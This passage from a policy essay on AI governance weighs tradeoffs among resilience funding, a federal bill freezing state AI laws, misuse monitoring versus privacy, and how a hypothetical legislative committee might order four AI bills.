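The same attacks are a reason not to rely on slow adoption for protection, since criminals can use a new system without the approval that may take a hospital years. Resilience also offers little against extinction or a permanent seizure of power, because it depends on enough of society surviving to recover. And it's hard to say what resilience to flattery would be. Warning people might help, but participants in the experiments preferred the flattering chatbot, so changing the default is probably more promising.

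Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 386 experts, and the vast majority wanted a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions. Funding may also be growing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, 50 times what the Humanity AI foundations have promised for their work. But this is a commitment rather than spending, and even a large total could leave a rural hospital without a backup system. A government should check what its own hospitals and utilities lack before it treats the whole field as neglected or well funded.

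### Where the aims conflict

Some bargains would trade protection against one kind of harm for protection against the other. The clearest example is the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

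PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope. Audits of four developers would not have replaced a state's protections for people whom a lender or employer treats unfairly. To judge such a bargain, a legislator needs to know which state rules would disappear and when the federal powers would start. The freeze would at least have been easy to reverse, because it would have expired after three years, whereas an override with no end date would last until Congress passed another law.

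Congress could require frontier testing without this exchange. It could override state laws on catastrophic risk, where a single national standard has obvious advantages, and leave state consumer law alone. The exchange exists because some legislators and companies want fewer state rules and others want federal safeguards, so each side can offer the other something. Supporters of frontier testing may decide that the exchange is worthwhile, but they should count the lost state protections against the bill.

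Monitoring for misuse conflicts with privacy. A developer that wants to catch people planning attacks has to scan conversations, including those that contain medical worries and family secrets. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning a serious attack. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 495 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If employees read every flagged conversation, they will invade the privacy of all those innocent people, but if they read only a few, they will miss most of the attackers.

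Developers can, for example, monitor only accounts that use the strongest hacking features. They could also make users prove their identity before using those features, which would protect other people's conversations but reduce some users' anonymity. Protecting children raises a similar problem, because a chatbot can apply a special default to minors only if it has some way to identify which users are minors. Privacy concerns therefore limit measures against both kinds of harm, and privacy advocates may oppose a bill that the two camps have agreed on.

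The two kinds of work also compete for specialists, because training an evaluator takes longer than approving more money. If a frontier test occupies six people for two months and a bias audit occupies two people for one month, each frontier test displaces six bias audits, provided the same people could do either. Often they couldn't, since an expert in network attacks may know little about employment law. Competition is strongest for people who understand how models work in general. Separate teams that share a small group of these people would limit this competition and let legislators see how much of each kind of work is being done.

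### Four bills and one committee

A hypothetical legislature's AI committee has four bills. It can finish two before an election and must leave the other two for a year. The first sets chatbot defaults for minors, including a procedure for responding to suicidal users and a rule that homework help starts with hints. The second requires independent bias audits of hiring tools. The third requires tests of frontier models before release and creates a power to delay publication of their weights. The fourth requires developers to publish behaviour specifications.

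The table shows where each problem falls on the grid and, for the reversibility test, who could undo a choice, how fast and at what cost.

| Bill | Place on the grid | Who could reverse the choice | Cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults for minors | Urgent and fairly local | The company, within days | More injuries that nobody can undo |
| Bias audits | Gradual and widespread | The vendor, by retraining its model | Perhaps 8,000 missed recommendations at one large vendor |
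| Frontier testing | Urgent, widespread and hard to reverse | Nobody, once the weights are public | Untested releases while abilities grow quickly |
| Published specifications | Less urgent and easy to correct | The developer, at any time | Weaker evidence for enforcing the other bills |

Black and Asian applicants missed roughly 8,000 recommendations a year, on average, at pymetrics. The committee can use this figure to gauge the scale of the harm, but the actual harm depends on how many of those recommendations would have led to jobs.

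Some of these placements are debatable. Hiring bias is urgent by one of the grid's criteria because it happens constantly, but less urgent by another because legislators can still correct it next year. The minors bill belongs in two cells because its suicide procedure addresses an immediate danger, while its homework rule concerns a gradual effect. The World Internet Conference report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in which an AI tutor that could provide answers improved their practice results. After losing access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. That is a good reason to try the homework rule in schools soon, but the committee could pass the suicide procedure without waiting for the results of that trial.

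A legislator who gives most weight to severe and irreversible harm would take up frontier testing first, then defaults for minors, bias audits and finally specifications. But the grid classifies risks, and a specification is a tool for dealing with them, so this order doesn't account for how much easier a specification would make it to enforce the other bills.

It also ignores how long each bill takes. In scheduling theory, one worker with several tasks can minimize the total harm from delay by dividing each task's harm per week of delay by the weeks it takes, then starting with the highest result. Suppose frontier testing needs ten weeks of committee time and each week's delay causes 10 units of harm, while specifications need one week and each week's delay causes 2 units. The results are 1 and 2, so specifications go first. The total harm is then 2 × 1 + 10 × 11 = 112 units, compared with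 10 × 10 + 2 × 11 = 122 in the other order. These figures are invented, but the rule means that a short, useful bill can deserve to go first even when a longer one matters far more, unless delaying the longer one by even a week would make it miss a deadline.

Different values would change the order further:

| What the legislator gives most weight to | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
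| Severe and irreversible harm | Testing | Minors | Bias audits | Specifications |
| Equal treatment as a right that the state may not trade away | Bias audits | Minors | Testing | Specifications |
| The long-term character of AI systems | Testing | Specifications | Minors | Bias audits |
| Harm that researchers or courts can already document | Minors | Bias audits | Specifications | Testing |

None of these legislators has to be wrong about the facts. The one who puts equal treatment first may accept that a catastrophe would be far worse than any number of unfair rejections, and still think a government must stop discrimination it knows about before guarding against other dangers. The one who cares about AI's long-term character gives specifications higher priority because they are easier to change before companies and users get used to them.

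Frontier testing ranks anywhere from first to last, so most of the argument will be about that bill. Defaults for minors never rank below third, so they are a natural first bill for a divided committee, and members could attach a short duty to publish the rules for those defaults. New facts could also change the order. If a developer announced that in March it would publish a powerful model's weights, every member who thought testing worked would have a reason to move the testing bill up, because a law passed in April would come too late for that model.
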